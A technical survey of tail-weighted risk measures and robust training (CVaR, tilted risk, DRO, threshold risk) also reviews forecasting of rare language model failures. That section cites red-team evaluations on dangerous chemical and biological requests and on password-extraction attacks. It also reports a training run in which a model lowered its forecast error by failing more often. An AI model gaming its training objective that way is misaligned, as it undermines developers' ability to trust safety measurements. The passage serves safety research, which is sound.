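Two risks with the same fundamental function can differ on losses that take more than two values. Fröhlich and Williamson mention the expected larger loss of two independent draws and the "Dutch" risk, which raises every loss below the mean to the mean and then averages. Both equal 1.286 on B, but on the version of B with extra losses of 10, the first is 2.023 and the second is 2.011. The fundamental function therefore summarizes a risk's tail sensitivity without fully describing the risk.

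Unlike CVaR and the two variants in the table, tilted risk isn't homogeneous, so its ratio to the mean changes with the size of the loss. At γ = 1, the ratio for the one-in-a-million event is only 1.7 if the loss is 1, but about 862,000 if the loss is 100. Tilted risk can therefore be almost identical to the mean when losses are small and almost identical to the maximum when they are large, and it too has no constant that links it to the mean.

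### Risks that the claim doesn't cover

The restriction to positive tilts is necessary because tilted risk with γ below zero is never above the mean. It is an example of what Lee and colleagues define as an *inverted* optimised certainty equivalent, which equals the mean minus a penalty. The average of the smallest losses in a sample is another example. DRO variants that discard the largest losses don't qualify either, although Holland's text suggests otherwise, because the cases above their cut-off have an average weight of 0.

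VaR can be lower than the mean, as it is for model B at β = 0.99. It can also be finite when the mean is infinite. For example, a Pareto loss with exponent 1 has a VaR of 100 at β = 0.99.

*Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) lists VaR as law-invariant but not as convex or coherent. VaR is not subadditive, and Cherny and Madan repeat an example from Artzner and colleagues of how large a loss this can hide. Each of 25 traders gains 1 with probability 24/25 and loses 100 otherwise, and exactly one of them loses each time. At β = 0.95, each trader's VaR is −1, the same as for a certain gain of 1, although each trader's expected loss is 3.04 and the group always loses 76 in total.

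## How much data a tail estimate needs

With a sample of 10,000 cases, the CVaR estimate at β = 0.99 is the average of the 100 largest losses. At β = 0.9999, it is just the largest loss. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 is absent from such a sample about 37% of the time, because 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.37. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 cases.

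Reweighting can't put weight on a failure that never occurred in the data. A Wasserstein ball can include losses that nobody has observed, but their size depends on the radius rather than on any evidence about the failure.

In the earlier example, the loss is 200 on one case in a million and 0 on the rest, and the true tilted risk at γ = 0.1 is about 62. About 1% of samples of 10,000 cases contain the failure, and these give an estimate of about 108. The rest give 0, so no sample of this size gives an estimate near the true value.

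### Sampling error when losses are bounded

Model B's severe cases are common enough to show up. A sample of 10,000 typically contains between 90 and 110 of them, and this variation alone produces the following errors:

| Risk of model B | True value | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.895 | 0.039 |
| χ², a = 0.02 | 1.68 | 0.08 |
| Tilted, γ = 0.1 | 4.62 | 0.34 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 8.4 | 0.79 |
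| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 40 | 2.3 |

The error of CVaR at β = 0.95 is 20 times that of the mean, since each severe case has 20 times the weight. This larger error doesn't make CVaR a worse basis for choosing a model, because the gap between A and B also grows, from 0.105 on the mean to 7.4 on CVaR. About one sample in 200 contains enough severe cases to rank A ahead of B on the mean. On CVaR, B would rank ahead only in a sample with six severe cases or fewer, which practically never happens.

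At β = 0.99 the sample value is also biased. It is 40 if the sample has at least 100 severe cases and lower otherwise, so it averages 38.4. Small training batches produce a larger bias for the same reason.

Lee and colleagues bound the sampling error of any optimised certainty equivalent. If no loss exceeds M, the bound scales with the steepest slope of φ and, for standard model classes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for the mean. The steepest slope is 1 for the mean, 1/(1−β) for CVaR and up to exp(γM) for tilted risk.

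This is pessimistic for CVaR. The loss exceeds the quantile in at most a fraction 1−β of cases, so the standard deviation of the excess is at most M√(1−β), and the error for a fixed model is at most of order M/√((1−β)n). Estimating CVaR from n cases is therefore about as hard as estimating an ordinary average from (1−β)n cases. Going from the mean to CVaR at β = 0.99 takes 100 times as much data, rather than the 10,000 times calculated from the slope alone.

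Tilted risk has no such cap on its weights. For a fixed model and a positive tilt, *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* bounds the gap between the true tilted risk and the sample's by

((exp(γM) − 1)/γ) × √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. As γ goes to zero, the first factor becomes M and the result is the usual bound for the mean. At γ = 0.1, the bound is 13 times the mean's if M = 40 and about 2,200 times if M = 100.

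### Sampling error with heavy tails

None of these bounds helps if losses have no upper limit. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit with the much weaker assumption that losses are never negative and that, for some p between 1 and 2, every candidate model has E[L^p] ≤ K^p. This allows the variance to be infinite, as it is for the Pareto loss with exponent 1.5, which meets the moment condition for any p below 1.5.

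For a fixed model and n independent cases, they state that with probability at least 1−δ the sample CVaR exceeds the true one by at most

(2K/(1−β)) × (log(2/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/p)

The factor 1/(1−β) comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The sample CVaR is the minimum over θ of the sample version of this formula, so it can't be higher than the value at the true quantile, θ = q. Its upward error is therefore at most the error in the sample average of (L − q)₊, divided by 1−β. This leaves the ordinary problem of estimating a mean from heavy-tailed data.

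Halving the error takes 4 times as many cases at p = 2, 8 times as many at p = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at p = 1.1. The bound for a trained model has the same form, but its numerator also includes a measure of the model class's complexity multiplied by log n. If the cases form a time series whose dependence decays exponentially, the effective sample size falls from n to about n/log n.

Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no training method can beat this rate on every distribution that meets the assumption. A missing failure shows why. Let the failure have probability 1/n, so that a sample of n cases misses it about 37% of the time. The assumption allows it to cost as much as K × n^(1/p). It then adds

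K × n^(1/p) / (n(1−β)) = (K/(1−β)) × n^(−(1 − 1/p))

to CVaR, and a developer whose sample lacks the failure can't tell whether it exists. The same argument without the division by 1−β gives the rate for the mean. Heavy tails slow both estimates equally, and CVaR pays an extra constant factor.

However, the bound's dependence on δ is too optimistic. A single loss of size (1−β)n raises the sample CVaR by about 1. With a power-law tail, the probability that a sample contains such a loss falls as a power of n, but the bound implies that it is exponentially small. Mulumudi and colleagues take the logarithmic dependence on δ from earlier results about the mean without deriving it, and it contradicts their own theorem on unstable choices. The rate in n still holds for a fixed model and a fixed δ. Clipping losses at K × n^(1/p), which they also analyse, restores a logarithmic dependence on δ.

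No comparable result exists for tilted risk with γ above zero, because the true tilted risk is infinite when losses have a power-law tail, so an estimate has no finite value to converge to. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* obtains the same rate under the same kind of assumption, but only for negative γ, which gives large losses less weight and which the paper uses to estimate the expected loss.

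### When one case decides which model wins

The theorem on unstable choices concerns two models whose true CVaRs differ by a fixed margin. Mulumudi and colleagues show that, with a probability that shrinks only as a power of n, changing one case in the sample changes which model has the lower sample CVaR. Their construction works as follows, with the models renamed C and D:

1. Each case has a number Z. It is zero for slightly more than β of the cases. For the rest it has a heavy tail, with P(Z > z) proportional to 1/(z^p (log z)²) for large z.
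2. Model C loses Z.
3. Model D loses nothing when Z is zero and Z + g otherwise, where g is a fixed surcharge. When Z is between n and 2n, D also gets a discount of kn. Here k is less than 1 but more than (1−β)g.
4. More than β of the losses are zero, so the best θ is zero and each model's CVaR is its mean divided by 1−β.
5. C is truly better when n is large. D pays the surcharge on nearly 1−β of cases, while the discount is so rare that its effect on the mean vanishes.
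6. Now suppose the sample contains exactly one case between n and 2n. The discount lowers D's sample average by kn/n = k, and the surcharges add at most (1−β)g. D wins. Replace that case with a zero, and C wins.

The probability of such a sample is of order n^(1−p)/(log n)². At p = 1.5, β = 0.95 and n = 10,000 it is at most about four in a million, so such samples are rare, although the theorem still rules out a guarantee. The construction is also contrived, because D's discount changes with the sample size.

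Mulumudi and colleagues present the instability as a difference between CVaR and the mean, but their example doesn't support that. Each CVaR in the example is the mean divided by 1−β, so ERM changes its choice on exactly the same samples as CVaR. The heavy tail causes the change in both cases.

They also argue that the choice of model under CVaR is stable only if the quantile is, and that the quantile can jump when few losses lie near it. Such a jump can be harmless, as it is for Model B at β = 0.99. In a sample of 10,000, the VaR is 0.5 with 100 severe cases and 40 with 101. In both samples, the sample CVaR is 40 and the severe cases have all the weight.

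### Extending the tail beyond the data

To estimate losses rarer than any in the sample, a developer has to extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers some justification. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distributions: one for power-law tails, one for lighter tails such as the exponential, and one for losses with an upper limit. The far tail can therefore have only a few shapes, and a developer can use moderately rare losses to tell which one applies. An exponential loss with mean 1 exceeds 4.6 in one case in 100. Each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 to that threshold, so the loss exceeds 9.2 in one case in 10,000. The Pareto loss with exponent 1.5 exceeds 21.5 in one case in 100. Each tenfold drop multiplies the threshold by 4.64, so the loss exceeds 464 in one case in 10,000.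 The method fails if the tail changes shape beyond the data.

DRO is another way to allow for an unknown tail, but standard balls can overstate it badly. Deo shows that with a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius a around the loss distribution, the worst-case CVaR is exactly the ordinary CVaR plus a/(1−β). This worst case is reached by shifting the largest 1−β of losses upwards by a/(1−β), which uses up the allowed distance a, and leaving the rest unchanged. For the exponential loss and a = 0.1, this raises CVaR from 5.6 to 15.6 at β = 0.99 and from 10.2 to 1,010 at β = 0.9999. The shifted tail starts much further out but decays no more slowly than before.

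A χ² adversary, by contrast, can raise the probability of a rare event from t to roughly √(2at), so an event with a true probability of order (1−β)² can be given a probability of order 1−β. For an exponential loss, squaring the tail probability doubles the loss level exceeded with that probability, and Deo finds that the worst-case CVaR is about twice the true one as β approaches 1. For a power-law tail, squaring the probability squares the loss level, and the worst-case CVaR grows twice as fast as the true one on a logarithmic scale.

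The overstatement can be infinite when the risk being maximised over the ball is sensitive to the tail. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) show in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* that, for normally distributed losses, the worst CVaR over a KL ball is finite but the worst tilted risk is infinite. The worst tilted risk can also be infinite over a χ² ball. An exponential loss with mean 2/3 has a finite tilted risk at γ = 1, but every χ² ball around its distribution, however small, contains distributions whose tilted risk is infinite. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the divergence to suit both the risk and the tail of the assumed distribution.

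Deo instead proposes a ball that excludes heavier tails and is centred on a tail extrapolated using extreme value theory. Deo calls the method rate-preserving because, for any radius in a fixed range, the worst CVaR in the ball grows at the same rate as the true CVaR as β approaches 1. The ratio of the two tends to 1 for light tails, but for power-law tails only the ratio of their logarithms does, so the estimate can still be wrong by a constant factor. In tests on simulated losses, Danish fire claims and stock returns, the method gave much lower values than χ² and Wasserstein balls without understating the risk.

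### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Pass-or-fail outcomes provide no basis for extrapolation until the first failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. A language model samples its output at random, so every prompt has some probability p, however small, of producing the unwanted behaviour. These small probabilities can add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

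Their forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Extreme value theory motivates the straight line, which means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.005% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.7% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p is about 10 and 5, so the factor is one half. The forecast for p is then about 8% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 29% for the worst in 100,000.

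Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A rival method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, which illustrates the danger of inferring the tail from typical cases.

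The tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and both sets of prompts came from the same distribution. The forecast also uses only ten scores, so it depends heavily on which prompts the evaluation happens to include.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a setting where the forecast is consistently too optimistic. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the highest score for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

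They trace the error to three sources. The top few scores are noisy, which on average pushes the forecast slightly too high. The tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Deployment may also include a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks, which makes the forecast too low. Better statistics can't fix the last problem if scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster.

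At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. The model could also reduce this error by becoming worse in a predictable way. In one run without safeguards, the error fell by a factor of nearly nine while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score, and adds a term to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

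The first test was a password game in which a small language model had to avoid revealing a secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. In the second test, an agent had to cross a grid that had traps in a few rare layouts. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new tasks.

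| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Direct risk minimisation | below 6 | 15 |
| Forecastability training, then correcting the forecast | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct risk minimisation, then correcting the forecast | below 6 | 26 |

A factor of 60 in squared error is a factor of about eight in the error itself. In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the gain was in predictability rather than safety. On the grid, direct risk minimisation did as well as forecastability training until Schwarzer and Niekum corrected the forecasts using the training tasks. Forecastability training did reduce the agent's worst shortfall more, by a factor of 3.5 compared with 2.6 for direct risk minimisation.

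Direct risk minimisation here means minimising the risk scores themselves. The main comparison doesn't include CVaR or tilted training. Schwarzer and Niekum expect such objectives to lower the highest scores without necessarily making them easier to forecast. If training lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape and the forecast can still be too low.

On the toxic prompts, their first training runs ruined the model's replies. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and gave better forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. A model can also learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covers only the first token, so they checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them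 only after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

The method still needs a lot of data at the start, because training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs. It saves data only afterwards, when the developer uses small evaluations to make repeated forecasts for new tasks.

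## Outliers, wrong labels and objectives that limit tail weight

The risks described so far give large losses extra weight even when those losses come from bad data. A photo of a cat may be labelled "dog", or a sensor may record −999 when it has no reading. A good model has a large loss on such a case, and the extra weight pushes the model towards fitting the error.

### Two meanings of "robust"

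DRO gives large losses more weight to protect against a changed distribution, while robust statistics gives them less weight to protect against bad data. A developer may well need both protections on the same data.

A large loss can come from a classifier's mistake or a wrong label, and its size doesn't show which. If a classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9 in either case. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the classifier also makes 100 real mistakes, about half of the large losses come from those mistakes. If it makes only 10, wrong labels account for 91% of the large losses, and CVaR at β = 0.99 mostly measures how little probability the classifier gives to wrong labels.

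CVaR also magnifies the effect of each wrong label. In this sample, a wrong label with loss x adds x/10,000 to the average loss but up to x/100 to CVaR at β = 0.99. Mulumudi and colleagues show that, under smoothness conditions, a small amount of contamination by a bad case with loss above the quantile shifts the trained model in proportion to that case's gradient, multiplied by 1/(1−β). If the loss is below the quantile, the gradient has no effect.

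### An index of robustness

In classical statistics, an estimator is robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. Under this definition, due to Frank Hampel, a change normally counts as small if it moves little probability, no matter how far. Moving one millionth of the probability from a loss of 0 to a loss of a billion is therefore a small change, but it raises the mean by 1,000. No law-invariant coherent risk, including the mean, is robust in this sense, while VaR essentially is.

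Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object that the definition of robustness favours risks that are insensitive to the tail and doesn't measure how robust a risk is. They make the usual distance between two distributions stricter by adding the difference between their averages of |L|^p, so changes in the tail count more as p increases. They find the smallest p at which a risk is robust and define its index of robustness as 1/p. For convex law-invariant risks, this p also indicates how many moments the loss needs for the risk to be finite.

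| Risk | Index |
|---|---|
| VaR | infinite |
| Mean | 1 |
| CVaR, any β | 1 |
| Cressie–Read DRO risk, c = 4 | 3/4 |
| χ² risk | 1/2 |
| KL risk, and tilted risk with γ above zero | 0 |

Krätschmer and colleagues give the index values for VaR, the mean and CVaR, and the others follow from their formula. CVaR has the same index as the mean because its case weights are capped and constant factors don't affect the index.

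They also prove that no convex law-invariant risk has an index above 1. A developer who wants a risk that is more robust to bad data than the mean must therefore choose a non-convex one, such as VaR, or use information other than the loss distribution.

### Discarding the largest losses

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to large real datasets where the test cases come from a subpopulation of the training distribution, and found that it performed poorly and gave unstable results. They traced the problem to outliers. Training became steadier when they removed suspected outliers from a dataset, and unstable again when they then flipped 20% of the labels.

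Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), adds one step to ordinary DRO training:

1. Compute the losses in a batch.
2. Discard the fraction ε of cases with the largest losses.
3. Find the worst-case weights for the remaining cases, as in DRO.
4. Update the model with the weighted gradients.

In effect, DORO deletes the fraction ε of the data whose removal makes the score lowest, then reweights the rest to make the score as high as possible.

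Holland extends the claim about tail sensitivity to robust variants of DRO, citing DORO. Model B, which loses 0.5 on 99% of cases and 40 on the rest, is a counterexample. With ε = 0.01, DORO deletes every loss of 40. The remaining losses are all 0.5, so the score is 0.5 at any radius, below the mean of 0.895.

| Fraction discarded | Mean of the rest | χ² risk, a = 0.02 | CVaR, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
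| ε = 0 | 0.895 | 1.68 | 40 |
| ε = 0.005 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 20.3 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.005 the DORO scores are still above the original mean. The χ² version falls below it once ε exceeds about 0.0083. But for every ε above zero, DORO excludes any severe enough failure with probability below ε, so Holland's extension fails in general. With CVaR at β = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, DORO averages the losses between the 0.9801-quantile and the 0.99-quantile. Ordinary CVaR at that level averages the losses above the 0.99-quantile, so the two scores have no cases in common.

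Choosing ε requires an estimate of how much of the data is bad. DORO also relies on bad cases having larger losses than real failures. Suppose 1% of the cases are mislabeled and have a loss of 10 each, while real failures have a loss of 40 each. With ε = 0.01, DORO would discard real failures and keep the mislabeled cases.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, add that DORO's training algorithm has no proven error bound. DORO's guarantees also rest on unusual assumptions, and don't reduce to the standard guarantees for learning with outliers when the radius is zero. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) also uses DORO's filter, adding it to a Bayesian form of DRO as an "optimistic" layer.

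### Negative tilts

Another option is to reduce the weight of large losses without deleting any. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reverses DRO by using the distribution in the ball with the lowest expected loss instead of the highest. This gives high-loss cases less weight, on the assumption that they are more likely to have wrong labels.

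With the KL divergence, the reversed problem leads to a negative tilt. If the penalty is 1/g per unit of divergence, the best-case weights are proportional to exp(−gL), and the score is the tilted risk at γ = −g. For model B, a tilt of −0.01 gives severe cases a weight of 0.68, and the model's score is 0.83. At −0.1, the weight falls to 0.02 and the score to 0.60. As γ goes to minus infinity, the score approaches the smallest loss.

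Yıldırım and colleagues tried negative tilts on the streaming problems described earlier. In the regression problem, the outliers lay four units above the main line. At γ = −0.5, a point that far from the fitted line has a squared loss of 16 and a weight of exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The fitted line settled close to the true line within a few hundred steps, while the ERM versions oscillated and ended farther from it.

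The result was the opposite in the detection problem, where the goal was to find the unusual cases. With a tilt of −0.2, the model raised fewer false alarms but missed about half of the rare class. Yıldırım and colleagues conclude that the sign of the tilt should depend on whether high losses are a nuisance or the target, so the developer has to know in advance which they are.

Negative tilts also make training harder. Li, Beirami and colleagues prove that a positive tilt preserves strong convexity, but for negative tilts they have to assume that the objective is well behaved. In the regression example, a line through the outliers is also a local minimum. At that minimum, the 90% of points on the main line have weights of about 0.0003 and so have little effect on the fit, which means the result depends on where training starts.

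If the data come in known groups, hierarchical tilted training can use a negative tilt within each group and a positive tilt between groups. Suppose one group has B's losses, with the losses of 40 coming from wrong labels, and the model loses 3 on every case in another group of equal size. At γ = 1 the groups' tilted risks are 35.4 and 3, so a positive tilt puts almost all the weight on the wrong labels. With a tilt of τ = −1 within each group, the risks become 0.51 and 3, so a positive tilt between the groups puts more weight on the second group, which the model serves badly. Li, Beirami and colleagues use hierarchical tilts for data that are both noisy and imbalanced.

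### Bad training data and a changed test distribution

Data can be corrupted before training, and the distribution can shift afterwards. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas argue that a method should treat these two problems separately, reducing to ordinary DRO when the training data are clean and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when the distribution doesn't change.

Some earlier methods fail the second test because they build the outliers into the set of distributions. The adversary can then delete a fraction ε of the training data, and it deletes the examples with the smallest losses because that raises the score most. Outlier-robust learning would instead delete the examples with the largest losses. For model B with ε = 0.01 and no other change, the score is 0.899, which is CVaR at β = 0.01.

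Their own method uses a 1-Wasserstein ball. For linear models, the penalty added to the average loss depends only on the size of the coefficients, so this risk doesn't give large losses extra weight. The main remaining task is to stop bad cases from distorting averages. At each step, the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the weighted average of the inputs instead of the plain average.

Even if an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the training cases, the method's worst-case loss is within order √ε of the lowest possible. This requires on the order of d/ε training cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. More data can't remove the √ε error, and quadrupling the contamination doubles it. The guarantee assumes inputs with bounded covariance and a convex loss with bounded slope, as in logistic regression. It doesn't cover neural networks, CVaR or the χ² risk.

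For CVaR, Mulumudi and colleagues combine trimming with medians:

1. Split the sample into blocks.
2. Within each block, average the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss at a given θ, after capping very large values.
3. Take the median of the block averages.
4. Minimise that median over θ and the model.

A bad case can distort only its own block, and the median stays reliable as long as most blocks are clean. If E[L^p] ≤ K^p, contamination adds an error of order

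(K/(1−β)) × ε^(1 − 1/p)

on top of the usual sampling error. When ε equals 1−β, this is K/(1−β)^(1/p), which is also the largest CVaR the moment assumption allows. So, leaving constants aside, the bound is informative only if the share of bad data is well below the tail fraction. At β = 0.99, with 1% of the data bad, the entire tail could consist of bad cases.

The method isn't practical for large models either. It has to compare candidates on a grid that covers all possible models, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

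### Telling hard cases from bad data

Recent papers differ on what a high loss indicates. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains an ensemble of networks that give extra weight to the high-loss cases in each batch. On CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the training labels randomly corrupted, the ensemble beat both methods without DRO and a version that gave extra weight to random cases. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels produce erratic losses during training, while cases from under-represented groups have steadily high losses and so receive the extra weight more consistently.

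That would give developers a useful signal, but the comparison doesn't show which cases the method selected. A wrong label also stays the same in every pass through the data, so the example's loss could stay high until the network memorises the label.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) assumes instead that a very low predicted probability for the recorded label suggests a labelling error. Cross-entropy produces its largest gradients in these cases. The paper proposes two losses whose gradient vanishes or changes direction there, so the model stops fitting those labels. Used during training alone, such a loss could also stop the model from learning rare cases that are difficult but correctly labelled.

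The paper mainly uses these losses inside systems that detect wrong labels. This may be a safer use, because a person can check the flagged cases before anyone removes them. The check adds information the loss doesn't contain. The developer can then train on the corrected data with CVaR or DRO.

### Unusually small losses

Trimming and negative tilts limit the influence of large losses, but losses can also be unusually small. A reward counts as a negative loss and may have no upper limit. The *unhinged loss* used in some classifiers is one minus the margin, which measures how far the score is on the correct side. This loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so a few correct answers with extremely large margins can offset many errors in the average.

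CVaR at a high β ignores such losses altogether, and a large positive tilt nearly does. Holland wanted a risk that could respond to both ends of the distribution, with a separate setting for how strongly it responds to extremes. The result is the *threshold risk*:

ηθ + E[ρ((L − θ)/σ)]

The function ρ is zero at zero and rises equally on both sides, so it measures how far a loss is from the threshold θ. A shape parameter α controls how fast ρ grows. The scale σ determines what counts as far, and η sets how much the threshold adds to the score. The developer can fix θ or choose it jointly with the model to minimise the score.

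With σ = 1, the weight on a case's gradient is the slope of ρ:

| Shape | ρ(x) | Weight 1 above θ | 10 above θ | 40 above θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | x²/2 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| α = 1 | √(1 + x²) − 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| α = 0 | log(1 + x²/2) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| α = −∞ | 1 − exp(−x²/2) | 0.61 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At α = 2, the weight keeps growing with the loss, while for α ≤ 0 the largest losses have little influence. Losses below θ get the same weights with a minus sign, so training pushes them up towards θ. The weights in CVaR, DRO and tilted training are never negative.

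If α = 2 and η = σ = 1, the best θ is the mean minus 1, and the risk equals the mean plus half the variance, apart from a constant. The case weights are then 1 + (L − mean), which is the same form as the χ² weights except that these weights can be negative. If α is below 1 and η is not zero, no best threshold θ exists because ρ grows too slowly to keep θ finite, so the developer has to choose a fixed value for θ.

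Small values of α help with heavy tails. When α is zero or less, the weight shrinks fast enough that one case's gradient stays bounded under squared and logistic losses, given bounded inputs and parameters. Holland proves that, under further conditions, gradient descent then finds a nearly stationary point with high probability, without the usual clipping of large gradients. The guarantee applies to the threshold risk and doesn't imply a low expected loss.

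### Flipping the tail

Holland drew 10,000 losses from a log-normal distribution shifted to have mean zero, then reversed their signs, which moved the long tail from the high side to the low side. At strong settings, such as β above 0.5 or γ above 1, CVaR, tilted risk and the χ² risk all fell sharply after the flip, but the threshold risk did not.

Exact values for the standard log-normal distribution, also shifted to mean zero, show how much the settings matter:

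| Risk | Long tail on the high side | Long tail on the low side |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| CVaR, β = 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| χ², a = 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mean + half the variance | 2.34 | 2.34 |

CVaR at β = 0.5 doesn't change, because the averages of the upper and lower halves are equally far from the mean. The χ² risk with a small radius barely changes, since it is roughly the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. These risks become strongly one-sided only when the developer gives the tail a lot of weight.

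### When a two-sided risk punishes improvement

A risk that treats both tails alike has a serious drawback in that it can fail monotonicity, as already seen with the mean plus the variance. Suppose a variant of model A loses 1 on 99% of cases and gains 40 on the other 1%. Its mean loss is 0.59, but its mean plus half its variance is 8.9, compared with 1 for A. A developer using this risk would choose A and give up the gains.

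Monotonicity prevents this result for every coherent risk and for tilted risk. Holland acknowledges that the threshold risk is not coherent. Its full score may not be monotonic, although the best threshold is. Negative weights can also make the training problem non-convex, even if the original loss is convex in the model's parameters.

Penalizing unusually low losses makes sense if they are a symptom of a problem, such as inflated coefficients that make a classifier's predictions look more confident. If the low losses are real savings or cures, a one-sided risk is the better choice.

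### Holland's experiments

The classification experiment used 500 simulated points, 95% of them from one class, with 5% of all labels flipped at random. On average, 23.75 of the 475 majority points receive the minority label, and 23.75 of the 25 minority points keep it. About half of the points labelled as minority are therefore mislabelled, and a method that gives this class extra weight also gives extra weight to the errors.

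Holland ran 15,000 steps of gradient descent from two starting classifiers, one good on the majority and the other good on the minority. With the unhinged loss, the threshold risk reached a stable and lower error rate from both starts and kept the classifier's coefficients small. The logistic loss gave almost the same pattern, but results with the hinge loss were less stable. For each type of risk, Holland reported the setting with the lowest final error on the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a developer could choose the best setting.

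The regression experiment used a well-known record of Belgian phone calls. It contains a run of extreme values that seem to come from a change in the recording system, so these outliers are bad data. In a second version, Holland multiplied one point by five, which made it extreme on both axes and gave it a strong influence on the fitted line.

CVaR and the χ² risk were always at least as sensitive to the outliers as ordinary least squares. Tilted risk could resist them with a negative γ, but it was hard to control. Across 20 values of γ between −0.025 and 0.025, the fitted line essentially jumped between two extremes. With the threshold risk, changing α moved the line smoothly from following the outliers to ignoring them, even in the second version. Replacing squared error with another convex loss, such as absolute error, can't make the line ignore a point so extreme on the horizontal axis.

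For this experiment, Holland set both θ and σ to the median loss of the initial line. This rule depends on a reasonable starting point, and in another example it made gradient descent stall.

On larger and cleaner datasets, including images of handwritten characters in 47 classes, the threshold risk made less difference. As α rose from 1 to 2, the test results moved smoothly from those of ERM to those of the mean plus half the variance, trading average loss against the spread of losses. Classification error didn't always change as smoothly.

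## When a tail-weighted objective picks the same model as the average

A developer can replace the mean loss with CVaR, tilted risk or a DRO risk and still get the same model. Apart from ties, this always happens when the loss records only whether an answer was right. It can also happen with cross-entropy if the model is flexible enough, or if it fits the training data so well that no large losses remain.

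### Losses of 0 and 1

Suppose a classifier loses 1 on every error and 0 on every correct answer, and its error rate is p. This loss has the same form as the single rare event considered earlier, so

CVaR = min(1, p/(1−β))

A deterministic classifier's CVaR under zero-one loss never falls as its error rate p rises, so the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that no training method can find a deterministic classifier with a lower CVaR than this one.

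The other risks also depend only on p. Tilted risk is (1/γ) log(1 + p(exp(γ) − 1)), and the χ² risk is p + √(2a × p(1−p)) until it reaches 1. For three error rates, the values are:

| Risk | 3% errors | 4% errors | 6% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Tilted, γ = 5 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| χ², a = 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
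| VaR, β = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of these risks is lower for a model with more errors, but CVaR and VaR can be equal for models with different error rates. At β = 0.99, all three models have a CVaR of 1 because their error rates all exceed 1%, so a developer who relied on CVaR alone could choose a model with twice as many errors as the best one. If at least one model has an error rate below 1−β, the models with the lowest CVaR are exactly those with the fewest errors.

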